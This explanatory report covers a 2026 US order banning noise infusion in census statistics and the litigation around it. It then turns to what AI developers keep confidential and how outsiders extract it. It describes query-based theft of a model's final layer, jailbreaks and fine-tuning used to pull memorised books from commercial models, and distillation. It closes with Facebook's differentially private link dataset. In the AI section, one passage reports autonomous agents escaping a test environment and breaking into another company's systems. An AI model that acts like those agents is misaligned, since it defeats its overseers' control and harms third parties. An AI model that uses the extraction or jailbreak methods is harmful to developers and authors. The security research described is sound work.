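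The plaintiffs sued under a 1997 law that lets people challenge unlawful statistical methods in the census. On 3 February 2026, a three-judge court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had missed a four-year deadline. According to *Intervenors' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Third Amended Complaint* (2026), a brief from the side defending the census, the court reasoned that the four years began on 26 April 2021, when the Bureau released the state populations, or at the latest on 12 August 2021, when it released the redistricting data. Even counting from the later date, the plaintiffs were about five weeks late.

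Two weeks after the dismissal, the plaintiffs filed a new complaint that left out differential privacy and attacked every form of imputation. Their main demand was a recount that might give Florida another seat in the House. A ruling against noise could not have changed Florida's number of seats, because the Bureau had published state populations without noise.

Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* records that the court dismissed the new complaint on 7 July because the plaintiffs lacked standing. To have standing, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. The plaintiffs cited a survey suggesting that the census had missed 3.48% of Florida's population. The intervenors answered that the survey could not show why people were missed, and that imputation only adds people to the count. The form of imputation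 that the plaintiffs had first challenged added 16,500 residents to Florida's count, more than in any other state but one.

The 1997 law allows a direct appeal to the Supreme Court, and the plaintiffs gave notice of one on 10 July. On 14 October, the Trump administration and the intervenors each asked the justices to uphold the dismissal. The administration has defended the 2020 census in court while banning one of the census's main methods. The National Redistricting Foundation pays for the intervenors' case. Writing for the foundation in *ICYMI*, Pedroso (2026) quotes its director calling the suit a "backdoor attempt to force a mid-decade census count". According to the Supreme Court's docket for *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026), the justices were due to discuss the appeal on 13 November, but no decision was listed in late November.

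The appeal won't settle how much noise is lawful. The two questions presented in the Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* (2026) are whether the plaintiffs have standing to challenge imputation and whether they sued in time. Without a ruling on noise, officials still had to decide what it means to "identify" a person under Title 13 and how much accuracy to give up to prevent identification.

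### The text of the order

The order, Department Administrative Order 216-26, took effect on 4 June 2026 and runs to fewer than a thousand words. It applies to the Census Bureau and to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the national accounts. The Department of Commerce ranks the methods of disclosure avoidance as follows:

1. Coarsening, such as rounding, grouping or giving ranges, is the preferred method for every statistical product.
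2. Suppression, or withholding values, is a last resort. The agencies may use it only when a law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would "substantially defeat" the accuracy or usability of the product.
3. The agencies may not use noise infusion for any product.

The order also requires the directors of the two agencies, with the Department's lawyers, to assess the laws that apply to each product before publication, partly because these laws differ in how much protection they require. The order does not override them. If coarsening can't make a table safe, the confidentiality law still requires the Bureau to withhold values or drop the table.

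The order defines noise infusion as changing a dataset by "adding random values, or noise, to certain entries", and does not mention differential privacy or swapping. Swapping moves real records to different places without adding values, but the Census Bureau counts it as noise infusion. The ban therefore covers both swapping and differential privacy, which replaced it in the 2020 census.

*How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) summarises how Bureau leaders interpreted the ban at the Joint Statistical Meetings conference in August. They said the ban also covers synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, when the Bureau would publish them as a final product. Staff may still use synthetic data to test code. They may also take random subsamples and use probabilistic rounding, because these methods leave the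 underlying records intact.

Probabilistic rounding shows how hard it is to draw this line. To round a count of 13 to a multiple of five, the Bureau could print 15 three times out of five and 10 the other two, so that the result averages 13. The printed number contains a random error, just as a noisy count does. Like rounding, the 2020 method left the confidential records unchanged and altered only the counts taken from them. So the Bureau may still publish some numbers with random errors, but it may not add the kind of noise that limits how much a table can reveal about one person.

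### Exemptions and delays

The ban applies only to new products, so the 2020 tables remain available. It also doesn't cover work that the Bureau does not officially endorse. Outside researchers in its research data centers may still protect their results with noise, and so may Bureau employees in a working paper or conference talk, as long as they add a disclaimer that the views are their own. The Bureau can use files that already contain noise in new products if it adds no more.

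The Bureau and Jarosz and colleagues expect different effects on different products:

| Product | Expected change |
|---|---|
| 2030 census | The Bureau must redesign protections that it had planned around noise |
| American Community Survey, five-year data | Gradual change; the release for 2029 will be the first without any noise |
| Job and commuting data based on state unemployment insurance records | Noise continues for now where agreements with 12 states require it |
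| County Business Patterns (local counts of firms and jobs) | The Bureau is looking for alternatives to noise |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to suppression |
| Local estimates of income and poverty | None at this time |

The order first had a major effect on the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly survey. On 4 August 2026, the Bureau announced an indefinite delay to the one-year figures for 2025. A month later, the Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations that use census data, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The coalition called the delay "a direct result" of the order and asked the Department to help the Bureau resolve it. The signatories included the American Statistical Association, the National Association of Counties and the National Association of Home Builders.

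The delay ended sooner than many had feared. The Census Bureau published its *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026) on 29 October, twelve weeks after announcing the delay. The release shows that the Bureau can produce a major survey under the order, but it doesn't show what will happen to data for villages. According to a Census Bureau (2026) bulletin, the main one-year tables cover only areas with at least 65,000 people, and a shorter supplementary set covers areas with at least 20,000. Smaller places depend on the five-year data and the census.

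For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to publish trial data in mid-2027 and use the public's comments in its decisions. In the earlier trials, users had only the swapped 2010 tables for comparison. This time the Bureau will also publish a simulated version of the confidential census file. Outside researchers will be able to compare protected tables with unprotected ones and test how well the protection resists an attack, without relying on the Bureau to check their results.

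### Why the Department banned noise

A Commerce Department spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that the order was meant to "maintain public confidence in our data" while protecting the people who supply it. She blamed "indiscriminate use of noise infusion—even when not mandated by law" for casting doubt on the Department's statistics. NPR asked for examples and got no reply. At the August conference, Bureau leaders said that noise changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain to users, and that the White House budget office had repeatedly raised concerns about it. According to Jarosz and colleagues, the Bureau leaders offered anecdotes but no solid research to support this reasoning.

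The complaint about confidence has some basis in the 2020 data. The Bureau published blocks that had residents but no occupied homes, and it couldn't give users a margin of error for the adjusted tables. A mayor can understand a population rounded to the nearest ten, or a cell marked as withheld, without knowing statistics. But these problems came largely from post-processing and from how the Bureau chose and explained its tables. The Department could instead have ordered it to publish noisy counts with margins of error, or exact population totals for every local government. A ban on all noise also removes methods that had caused few complaints, such as the ones the Bureau used for business data.

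The Department's point about the law is harder to assess. If some products need less protection than others, it makes sense to review each one and remove noise where no law requires it. The order requires such a review but also decides the outcome, because it bans noise even in products that the law protects very strictly.

### Why less noise can mean less information

George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, told the August conference that its interpretation of Title 13 had not changed. The Bureau believes the statute forbids tables from which someone could rebuild records and identify people. If it gives up noise, it must publish fewer or less detailed tables to keep that standard, or accept more risk. The Population Association of America's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), which five professional bodies issued together, predicts "less privacy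 for our personal information, or less usable data, or both".

Suppose a village has 60 residents, of whom 52 are white, 7 are Black and 1 is American Indian. If the Bureau withholds only the 1, anyone can recover it by subtracting 52 and 7 from 60, so the Bureau has to withhold a second number. If it hides the 7, readers learn only that the two groups add up to 8. Protecting one person has then removed two of the three counts. The same 7 might also appear in tables by age or sex, where the Bureau would have to hide more numbers.

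Exact counts for overlapping areas cause a similar problem. If a village has 512 residents and a school district made up of the village and one farmhouse has 515, three people live in the farmhouse. If the Bureau also published exact counts by race for both areas, a reader could subtract again and learn the race of everyone in the house. To prevent this, the Bureau would have to find all such pairs and withhold at least one count from each. If it instead added noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each total, the noise in the difference would have a standard deviation of about 2.8, and a reader could learn little about a household of three.

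Coarsening also makes numbers less accurate. Rounding to the nearest ten gives an error with a standard deviation of about 2.9, which is more than the noise the Bureau added to county (2.2) and tract (2.5) populations in 2020. Rounding is even worse for users who add up small groups. If a hundred villages each have three residents from the same ethnic group, every count rounds to zero, so the total is zero instead of 300. If each count instead had unadjusted noise with a standard deviation of 3.2, the total would fall within about 32 of 300 two times out of three. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), from APDU, an association of data users, also argues that modern methods are in many cases more accurate than rounding.

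A policy that measures accuracy only by the published numbers will favour publishing fewer of them, because a withheld number can't count as an error. Large areas will gain little from exact figures, since the 2020 noise barely affected them. Withholding numbers will mainly hurt small areas. APDU points out that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 residents, and that a school planner who needs the number of five-year-olds might get only a count for a five- or ten-year age group.

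The last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. Bureau leaders told the conference that it had less detail on race, no counts of the voting-age population, and block data for only some areas. A similar file in 2030 would make many voting-rights cases very difficult, since challengers need to know the racial mix of the voting-age population in small areas. John Abowd, who led the switch to differential privacy, told NPR that coarsening was "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically" and that most political mapmakers would probably find the result unusable. Abowd has a stake in the method the Department banned, but the Bureau's current leaders partly agree with him. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that they conceded the rule would make it impossible to publish some data.

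Small places could still gain from the order. It would allow the Bureau to publish an exact population for every town and reservation, as the National Academies panel recommended, and to protect residents by cutting detail about age, race and households. A village that needs only its total would then be better off than in 2020. Villages that need more detail may have to send someone to a secure research data center, which few can afford. The Bureau has promised only to explore how to meet the needs of small communities.

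The order may also lead the Bureau to stop collecting some data. Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked plans for the 2030 census cite the order as grounds for not asking about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. They see this as a pretext. Confidentiality does not require dropping the questions, because the Bureau could collect the answers and publish them only for large areas. But the plans were a draft, and they don't prove that the Department issued the order to remove these questions.

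### Policy or method?

Bureau leaders defended the order as a policy decision. They said that detail, accuracy and confidentiality trade off against one another, and that politically accountable officials should decide how to balance them. At least three audience members objected that the Department had gone further than that. They accepted that it could put accuracy first, but thought specialists should decide which technique achieves it.

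The audience members have the better argument about this order, because it restricts the Bureau's techniques without saying how to balance privacy against accuracy. Somebody has to choose how much risk to accept, and a minister can reasonably do it. The Department could have set a maximum error for town populations, a minimum level of detail for redistricting, or a limit on how often an attacker may succeed, but the order contains no such targets. Bureau leaders told the conference that they would decide how much risk was acceptable case by case, after assessing each product. The staff who know most about the tools now have fewer to choose from, and the Department has not told them what result to aim for.

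Policy and method are not always easy to separate. Noise produces a complete table with errors in it, whereas suppression leaves gaps in an otherwise correct table. Whether a government should publish figures it has deliberately altered is partly a question of values, and people who understand the mathematics equally well can disagree about it. Someone who thinks it should not could support the ban even after accepting that a lot of data will be lost. The Department would have a stronger case if it had made this argument openly and admitted the loss. Instead, it has presented the ban as a way to make statistics more accurate.

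Critics also object to how the Department made the decision. Department orders are internal directives, so the law did not require public notice or comments, and the Department asked for none. The five professional bodies want it to withdraw the order or, failing that, to publish a plan and let the public comment before any product changes. The Bureau had also chosen its 2020 method before consulting the wider public, but it then published trial files and changed its settings in response to complaints. The 2026 order took effect the day it was issued, and users will wait until mid-2027 to see what a census without noise might look like.

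A new administration could revoke the order after taking office in January 2029, about fourteen months before the next census. By then the Bureau will have spent more than two years designing tables without noise, after losing experienced staff to the current administration's job cuts. It would have to either keep a system that its new leaders might not want or change methods late again. The National Academies panel blamed late changes for many of the problems in 2020.

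## What are AI developers protecting, and can queries expose it?

AI developers protect model weights, training text, user records, trade secrets, and details of safeguards. Using only queries, researchers have recovered one layer of some older models and long passages from memorised books, and have roughly estimated model size. Outsiders can also copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. User records are less exposed to queries because they are not part of the model.

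### Five things to protect

Companies resist deeper access because of trade secrecy and privacy, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). Trade secrecy and privacy protect different people.

| Material | Who is harmed if it gets out | Why the developer keeps it confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer; the public, if someone removes the safety training | Mainly commercial, plus the developer's own safety commitments |
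| Personal or licensed text in training data | People named in it; authors and publishers | Largely legal: privacy law, copyright and licences |
| User records | Users and the people they write about | Largely legal: privacy law and promises to customers |
| Trade secrets, such as the mixture of training data | The developer | Commercial |
| Details of safeguards | The public, if attackers learn to get round them; the developer | Mainly the developer's own safety policy |

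Trade-secret law lets a company act against people who steal its methods, but doesn't stop the company from sharing them. A developer can therefore choose to show an auditor its weights or data mixture, but it can't waive a user's privacy or an author's copyright.

User records include uploaded files as well as conversations, according to *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 security studies (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

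Some secrets leak without anyone querying a model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI report (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), describes two cases. In one, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the computing systems Google uses to train its models. In the other, a contractor working for Anthropic left open an online folder containing guidance on which websites to use for fine-tuning.

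### Recovering part of a model

The best-known theft of weights through queries was an authorised experiment, described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

A language model gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. The final layer calculates these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, usually a few thousand. The length of that list is the model's width. Because so many scores come from so few numbers, the scores follow a pattern that an outsider can detect.

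Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only four tokens and a width of 2. One prompt gives the scores (1, 0, 2, 1), another gives (0, 1, 1, 3), and a third gives (2, 1, 5, 5), which is twice the first list plus the second. If every further list is a mixture of the first two, the width must be 2. Those two lists also describe the final layer, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

OpenAI's interface didn't show all the scores, but Carlini and colleagues worked them out from the few probabilities it did show and a setting that let users make chosen tokens more or less likely. Extracting the final layer cost about $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5, they measured only the layer's width, for $200 and $800, and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost ten times as much. OpenAI had given permission and confirmed the results. The researchers saw no immediate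 practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extract the layers behind it.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial providers now show at most the probability of the token the model produced, and no longer let users adjust the scores. They designed a new attack to work within these limits and tested it on 32 open models. Its estimates of width were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with more than three billion parameters, its estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%. The attack needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at a dollar per million.

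Even an interface that returns only text reveals something about a model's size, because larger models memorise more of famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) derives minimum sizes for 21 closed models by measuring how well they continue such texts.

The restrictions therefore blocked the precise attack, and outsiders could only make estimates. But they also removed features that researchers had used for legitimate work, and token probabilities are part of the grey-box access that auditors want. A provider may not have to remove all of these features. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) studies interfaces that show only the order of the most likely tokens. A long ranking lets an outsider approximate the final layer. A shorter ranking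 can prevent this while still identifying the model, which could help an auditor check that a company hasn't substituted a different one.

### Extracting memorised text

A model has memorised a passage if its weights store the passage in some form. An outsider extracts the passage by getting the model to reproduce it. Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, because shorter matches can be coincidences. Larger models tend to memorise more, as do models trained on the same text many times. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes an early case in which GPT-2 reproduced people's contact details.

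Long matches are uncommon but not negligible. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) covers three open models, with ten answers to each of about a thousand prompts per dataset. Between 1.8% and 3.1% of prompts produced at least one answer with a full match of at least 20 tokens or a matching stretch of at least 50. These rates don't show how much someone could extract by trying hard to get a particular text.

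Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, did try hard. In August and September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening words of well-known books and kept asking for more. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. From the first Harry Potter book, they extracted:

- 95.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet
- 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro
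- 70.3% with Grok 3
- 4.0% with GPT-4.1

Claude and GPT-4.1 complied only after a jailbreak, a prompt altered to get round a model's safety training. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Another model was known to have memorised most of the books, yet most attempts recovered 10% or less. Ninety days after the researchers warned the companies, the method still worked on some of the systems.

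Fine-tuning can expose more. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained three models to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of other books. Before this training, GPT-4o reproduced no stretch longer than 26 words. Afterwards, the longest stretches exceeded 460 words. Liu and colleagues also report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

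Cooper, who co-wrote the study with Ahmed, accepts the long stretches as genuine but calls the 85–90% figure invalid. That figure includes any match of five consecutive words, pooled across 100 answers per excerpt, and the summaries sometimes contained phrases from the book. Liu and colleagues report that chance matches in their controls were well below their results, but Cooper says the paper lacks the controls needed to show how many matches are false. Ruggles and Van Riper had made a similar objection to the Census Bureau's match rates.

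Liu and colleagues' own breakdown largely supports Cooper. When they fine-tuned a model on one author and tested it on others, 76.6% of the matched words were in stretches of fewer than ten words, and only 5.6% were in stretches of 50 or more. The evidence is much stronger for a few books, such as *Coraline*, where stretches of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the book.

Bucknall and Trager also list fine-tuning among the things safety researchers need, so giving auditors this access does increase the risk to authors. But Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini through interfaces that OpenAI and Google offered to customers, so refusing a vetted auditor the same access would do little to protect the books.

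### Copying a model's abilities

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without learning any of its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers to many prompts and trains another model to give similar ones. In 2025, OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this through large-scale automated querying. Hurel and colleagues note that OpenAI alleged misuse of its interface, not a break-in. Goyal and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still list distillation among the things outsiders can do with ordinary access.

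According to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), attackers trying to copy a model send many queries that each look plausible, so a provider can detect the copying only by looking for patterns across them.

The number of queries can help distinguish audits from copying. Carlini and colleagues needed up to 20 million queries to recover ada's final layer, whereas Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection in language models with at most 3,000 queries per model. A query limit could therefore block some attacks while still allowing many audits. It would protect memorised text less. Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 attempts to get past Claude's safeguards for the Harry Potter book, and they didn't need a jailbreak for Gemini or Grok.

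### Reaching users and safeguards

A model may memorise parts of user conversations and repeat them, but only if its developer trains on them. Zhou and colleagues also describe attacks on the shared computers that run the models. Attackers have inferred other customers' prompts from small differences in response time, and read encrypted answers from the sizes of data packets. An audit interface would need protection against such attacks even if it never displayed a user record.

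Safeguards are easier to study, because every refusal shows something about what a model will and won't do. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety filters learn how to bypass them. The evaluators' findings could help attackers if they leaked. An auditor who tests safeguards can't avoid producing such information, so the developer has to control who sees the results.

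### Public tables and vetted auditors

The 2010 census tables and the old AI interfaces leaked in a similar way. Each answer seemed harmless, but together the answers gave an outsider enough equations to solve for something confidential.

The Census Bureau publishes its tables to everyone and can't take them back, so it has to protect them against any attacker, including one with better methods decades later. An AI developer can close an account or change an interface, as OpenAI and Google did in 2024, but it can't take back what people have already learned.

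Auditors are also few, and developers know who they are. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and auditors screen staff, log sessions, forbid distillation and require auditors to destroy data afterwards. Charnock and colleagues add non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. The closest census equivalent to such an auditor is the sworn researcher in a research data center.

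These controls reduce the chance of a leak, but a leak from a vetted auditor could expose much more than an ordinary customer could extract. In 2023, Meta vetted researchers before giving them copies of its LLaMA model, but the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Auditors who work for several developers could also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, and think that safeguards from other industries can probably manage the risk.

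### Which access is most dangerous?

Hurel and colleagues rated the risks of different kinds of access after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. The table shows some of their ratings, with the most dangerous access first. A dash means they gave no rating.

| Access | Model theft | Rebuilding the developer's methods | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
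|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, and queries and evaluation results the least dangerous. Reading the internals and seeing the training data fall in between, but their order is less certain because the dangers differ. Someone who can read the internals might steal the model, while someone with the training data might learn how to build a similar one.

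Despite the "high" rating for queries, an auditor who tries to jailbreak a released model adds little danger, because anyone with an account can do the same. The risk is greater when an auditor tests an unreleased model or a version without its usual safeguards.

The rating for reading internals depends on how the auditor reads them. Theft is a serious danger if the auditor can copy the weights, but much less so in a secure research environment. Even there, the developer would have to check results carefully, because someone who sees enough of a layer's inputs and outputs can work out much of the layer's weights.

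Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and many of their examples come from outside third-party evaluation. Google supported the project, and staff from AI developers took part in the workshops. The ratings cover only dangers, so they can't show whether an audit is worth the risk. They also have no category for user records, so they offer little guidance on the kind of access most like the census case.

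### The developer's interest in the result

The Census Bureau withholds individual census responses because a statute protects the people who gave them. It also has a reputation to defend, but it has little to lose if a demographer finds that a county is ageing. An AI developer, however, may lose a lot from an audit, because the auditor might find a danger that delays a release or evidence that helps someone sue.

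These interests overlap in copyright disputes. Ahmed and colleagues describe two American rulings that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying. In both, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had not shown the models could reproduce substantial parts of their works. A German court, in a ruling then under appeal, found that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. Cooper reports that actual and prospective plaintiffs have asked about using the fine-tuning results in court.

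Memorised passages can also reveal where a developer got its data. Liu and colleagues found that about 90% of the extracted stretches longer than 150 words did not appear in two large collections of web text, while 80 of their 81 test books were in known collections of pirated books. They see this as strong circumstantial evidence that the developers trained on complete copies. Blocking extraction protects authors from copying, but it also makes it harder for them to find out that a company used their books.

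A developer can also influence what the public learns from an audit. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, including users' conversations and dangerous details about safeguards, but also facts that would merely embarrass the company. Readers of the report can't tell which of these OpenAI removed.

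## What happened when Facebook gave researchers noisy data?

In 2020, Facebook gave outside researchers counts of how people had used 38 million web links, with noise added for differential privacy. The noise barely affected national totals but overwhelmed the counts for most individual links. Facebook distorted the totals far more by deliberately leaving out links that few people had shared publicly and accidentally leaving out about half of its US users.

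### A promise made after a scandal

In 2018, the Harvard political scientist Gary King visited Facebook to persuade it to share data with academics. While he was packing to leave, he got an email about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained millions of users' data without their consent. Three days later, he received a request for a study of the 2016 election, according to the slides *Statistically Valid Inferences from Privacy Protected Data* (King, Evans and colleagues, 2020).

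King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily instead set up Social Science One, an organisation that would choose the researchers. Facebook would have no say in the choice and no right to approve findings before publication. King and Persily write in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they expected to have data ready in two months, but it took twenty. Facebook (2020) reported contributing more than $11 million and 20 full-time staff.

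The law caused most of the delay. Facebook sometimes argued that European privacy law and its own settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US regulator, barred researchers from analysing data about individuals, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but acknowledged that Facebook had just paid a $5 billion fine and would bear the risk if they were wrong. In a 2021 letter, the FTC told Facebook that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, according to the technology site Input. So Facebook had probably overstated how much the settlement restricted research, though the letter did not address European law.

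Facebook's engineers first proposed traditional anonymisation, according to *Dear Differential Privacy, Put Up or Shut Up*, a critic's history of the project. King and Persily thought that grouping the data by link, vetting researchers and monitoring their work would be enough. After more than a year of talks, they accepted differential privacy, which they called "a technological solution to a political problem", because Facebook's lawyers would accept it too.

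### What the dataset held

According to Meta's *URL Shares FAQ*, the 2020 release contained 37,983,353 links and about 635 billion rows, with more than 10 trillion numbers in all. The data covered January 2017 to July 2019, so nobody could use it to study the 2016 election.

Each row gave the number of users in one country, age group and gender who had viewed, clicked, shared, liked, commented on or otherwise reacted to a link in a given month. Facebook also divided US users by political leaning, which it estimated from the pages they followed. Researchers had to run their queries on Facebook's own research platform, so both the controlled environment and the noise protected the data.

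The noise protected single actions, such as "Alice shared this link", whereas the census noise protected a person's whole record. The privacy losses from one person's actions add up. Facebook therefore set the noise for each type of action so that 99% of users had an ε of at most 0.41 for all their actions of that type, according to the privacy blog *Ted is writing things*. Across all types, 96.6% of users had an ε of at most 1.69. Both figures use a δ of 10⁻⁵. The most active users had weaker protection.

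For one type of action, the corresponding ρ was 0.0052, about 1/500 of the 2.63 in the census redistricting file. The two guarantees cover different things, but Facebook's is much stricter.

### Good totals, poor counts for single links

The noise had a standard deviation of 14 for shares and 2,228 for views in every row. Views needed more noise because people view many more links than they share.

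One link's US figures for one month fill 126 rows, one for each combination of seven age groups, three genders and six political groups. If you add up the shares in those rows, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 14 × √126, or about 157 shares. A link that 100 Americans had shared could easily appear to have 300 shares, or minus 100. The noise in total views has a standard deviation of about 25,000.

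For a million links with 100 shares each, the true total is 100 million, and the 95% margin of error is only about 308,000 either way, or 0.3%.

Guess, Aslett and colleagues (2021), in *Cracking Open the News Feed*, designed their study around the noise. They took nearly a million links to news articles from 2018 and reported only sums over many rows. About 84% of shares and 89% of views went to sources that professional raters considered credible, and the margins of error were so small that they barely showed on most charts. *Uncovering the structure of the French media ecosystem* (2021) also found the noise low enough to estimate how popular each news source was.

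Researchers who wanted to study individual links had more trouble. One of them, Cody Buntain, told Robinson (2023) in an interview in *Cracking the Privacy Code* that a "major complaint" was that nobody understood the effects of the noise well, and much of the data might therefore be useless. In *Measuring the Ideology of Audiences for Web Links and Domains*, Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2023) worked out how much activity a link needed before they could reliably estimate its audience's political leaning. Their estimates for whole websites correlated closely with earlier studies (above 0.87). They could also study popular links individually, and found that some *New York Times* articles did well among conservatives. But Buntain concluded that noise might swamp the signal in the "vast majority" of the dataset, and that Facebook should reconsider its protections.

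### Why noise flattens a regression line

Many social scientists wanted to run regressions. A small example shows why noise flattens the fitted line, as it also does with census data.

Suppose that links with 10 shares get 20 comments and links with 30 shares get 60. Each extra share goes with two extra comments, so the true slope is 2. Now let the noise add or subtract 10 shares with equal probability, and leave the comments exact:

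| True shares | Noise | Published shares | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | +10 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | −10 | 20 | 60 |
| 30 | +10 | 40 | 60 |

The published shares run from 0 to 40 instead of from 10 to 30, while the comments still run from 20 to 60. The noise has stretched the data sideways, so the best-fitting line is flatter. Its slope is the covariance of published shares and comments (200) divided by the variance of published shares (also 200), which is 1, half the true slope. More links would not help, because the noise would spread out their published shares too.

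Noise in the comments alone would scatter the points up and down without changing the slope on average.

With several explanatory variables, the errors are harder to predict. Suppose an outcome rises by 2 for each unit of one variable and falls by 1 for each unit of another. Both variables have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If noise with a variance of 1 affects only the first variable, an ordinary regression estimates the two effects as about +0.5 and +0.2. The second estimate has the wrong sign, even though its variable contains no noise, because the regression uses that variable as a partial substitute for the first.

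### The Evans and King correction

Like the Census Bureau, Facebook published the size of its noise, so analysts could undo the flattening. Evans and King (2022) adapted older measurement-error methods to this dataset in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*. In the example above, noise makes up half of the variance of the published shares, so the correction doubles the slope to 2. Evans and King released free software for the method, and Facebook produced its own version.

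The correction makes the results less certain. If the uncorrected slope of 1 had a margin of error of 0.3, doubling the slope would also roughly double the margin. If noise made up 99% of the variance, the correction would multiply both by about 100, and the result would be useless unless the analyst had a huge number of links. King and Persily compared the loss to having a large sample instead of the full data. The comparison is fair for broad patterns across millions of links, but not for a study of fifty links from one disinformation campaign.

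The method covers linear regression and simple descriptive statistics. For more complicated measures, researchers often had to limit their analysis to heavily used links and sites.

### The links that Facebook left out

Facebook included a link only if about 100 people had shared it publicly, to keep out private photo albums and payment pages, whose addresses alone might reveal something. *Research note* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2021) showed that this rule distorted the results much more than the noise did.

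Researchers compared the dataset with Nielsen's web-browsing records for a representative panel of Americans. The dataset included 84% of the fake-news links that the panel had clicked on Facebook, compared with 50% of links to other news and 23% of all other links. People who spread fake news want an audience, so their links pass the dataset's threshold for inclusion more often. The dataset therefore made fake news look about four times as common as it was.

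Noise with a known size and an average of zero would not have caused this bias. Allen and colleagues suggested dropping the threshold and relying on noise alone, or identifying rarely shared links only by their website. They thought lowering the threshold might not help much, because the proportion of fake news jumped as soon as they excluded links with no public shares.

### Half of the users were missing

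In August 2021, Facebook published a report on the most widely viewed content in the United States. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the report did not match the data Facebook had given researchers, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). Alba reported in *The New York Times* that the data covered only about half of Facebook's US users (*Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, 2021). The other half had not engaged with political pages enough for Facebook to estimate their political leanings.

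Facebook said it had accidentally limited the data to users with a political score. It apologised by email and on a call with 47 people, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021). Input reports that researchers said they had lost months of work, and that one person on the call feared for students' doctorates.

Two teams that repeated their studies found less damage than this suggests. Guess and colleagues calculated that their original data had held 77.3% of the shares and 59.1% of the views, since politically active users share more. Their estimates changed slightly, but the patterns did not. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in *Addendum to: Research note*, got these figures for clicks in December 2018:

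| Share of clicks | Nielsen panel, all links | Facebook data, original | Facebook data, corrected | Nielsen panel, only links in the Facebook data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 2.5% | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Other news | 24% | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| Not news | 74% | 52% | 57% | 55% |

The error had made Facebook look worse, because the missing users clicked on less fake news. Facebook is therefore unlikely to have left them out to hide misinformation, though this doesn't prove that the omission was an accident.

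### Did the noise hide the error?

None of the published accounts settles this. The noise could not have hidden the gap in national totals, because almost a quarter of the shares in Guess and colleagues' data were missing, and noise would change a total that large by well under 1%. Giglietto found the mismatch in data that still contained the noise.

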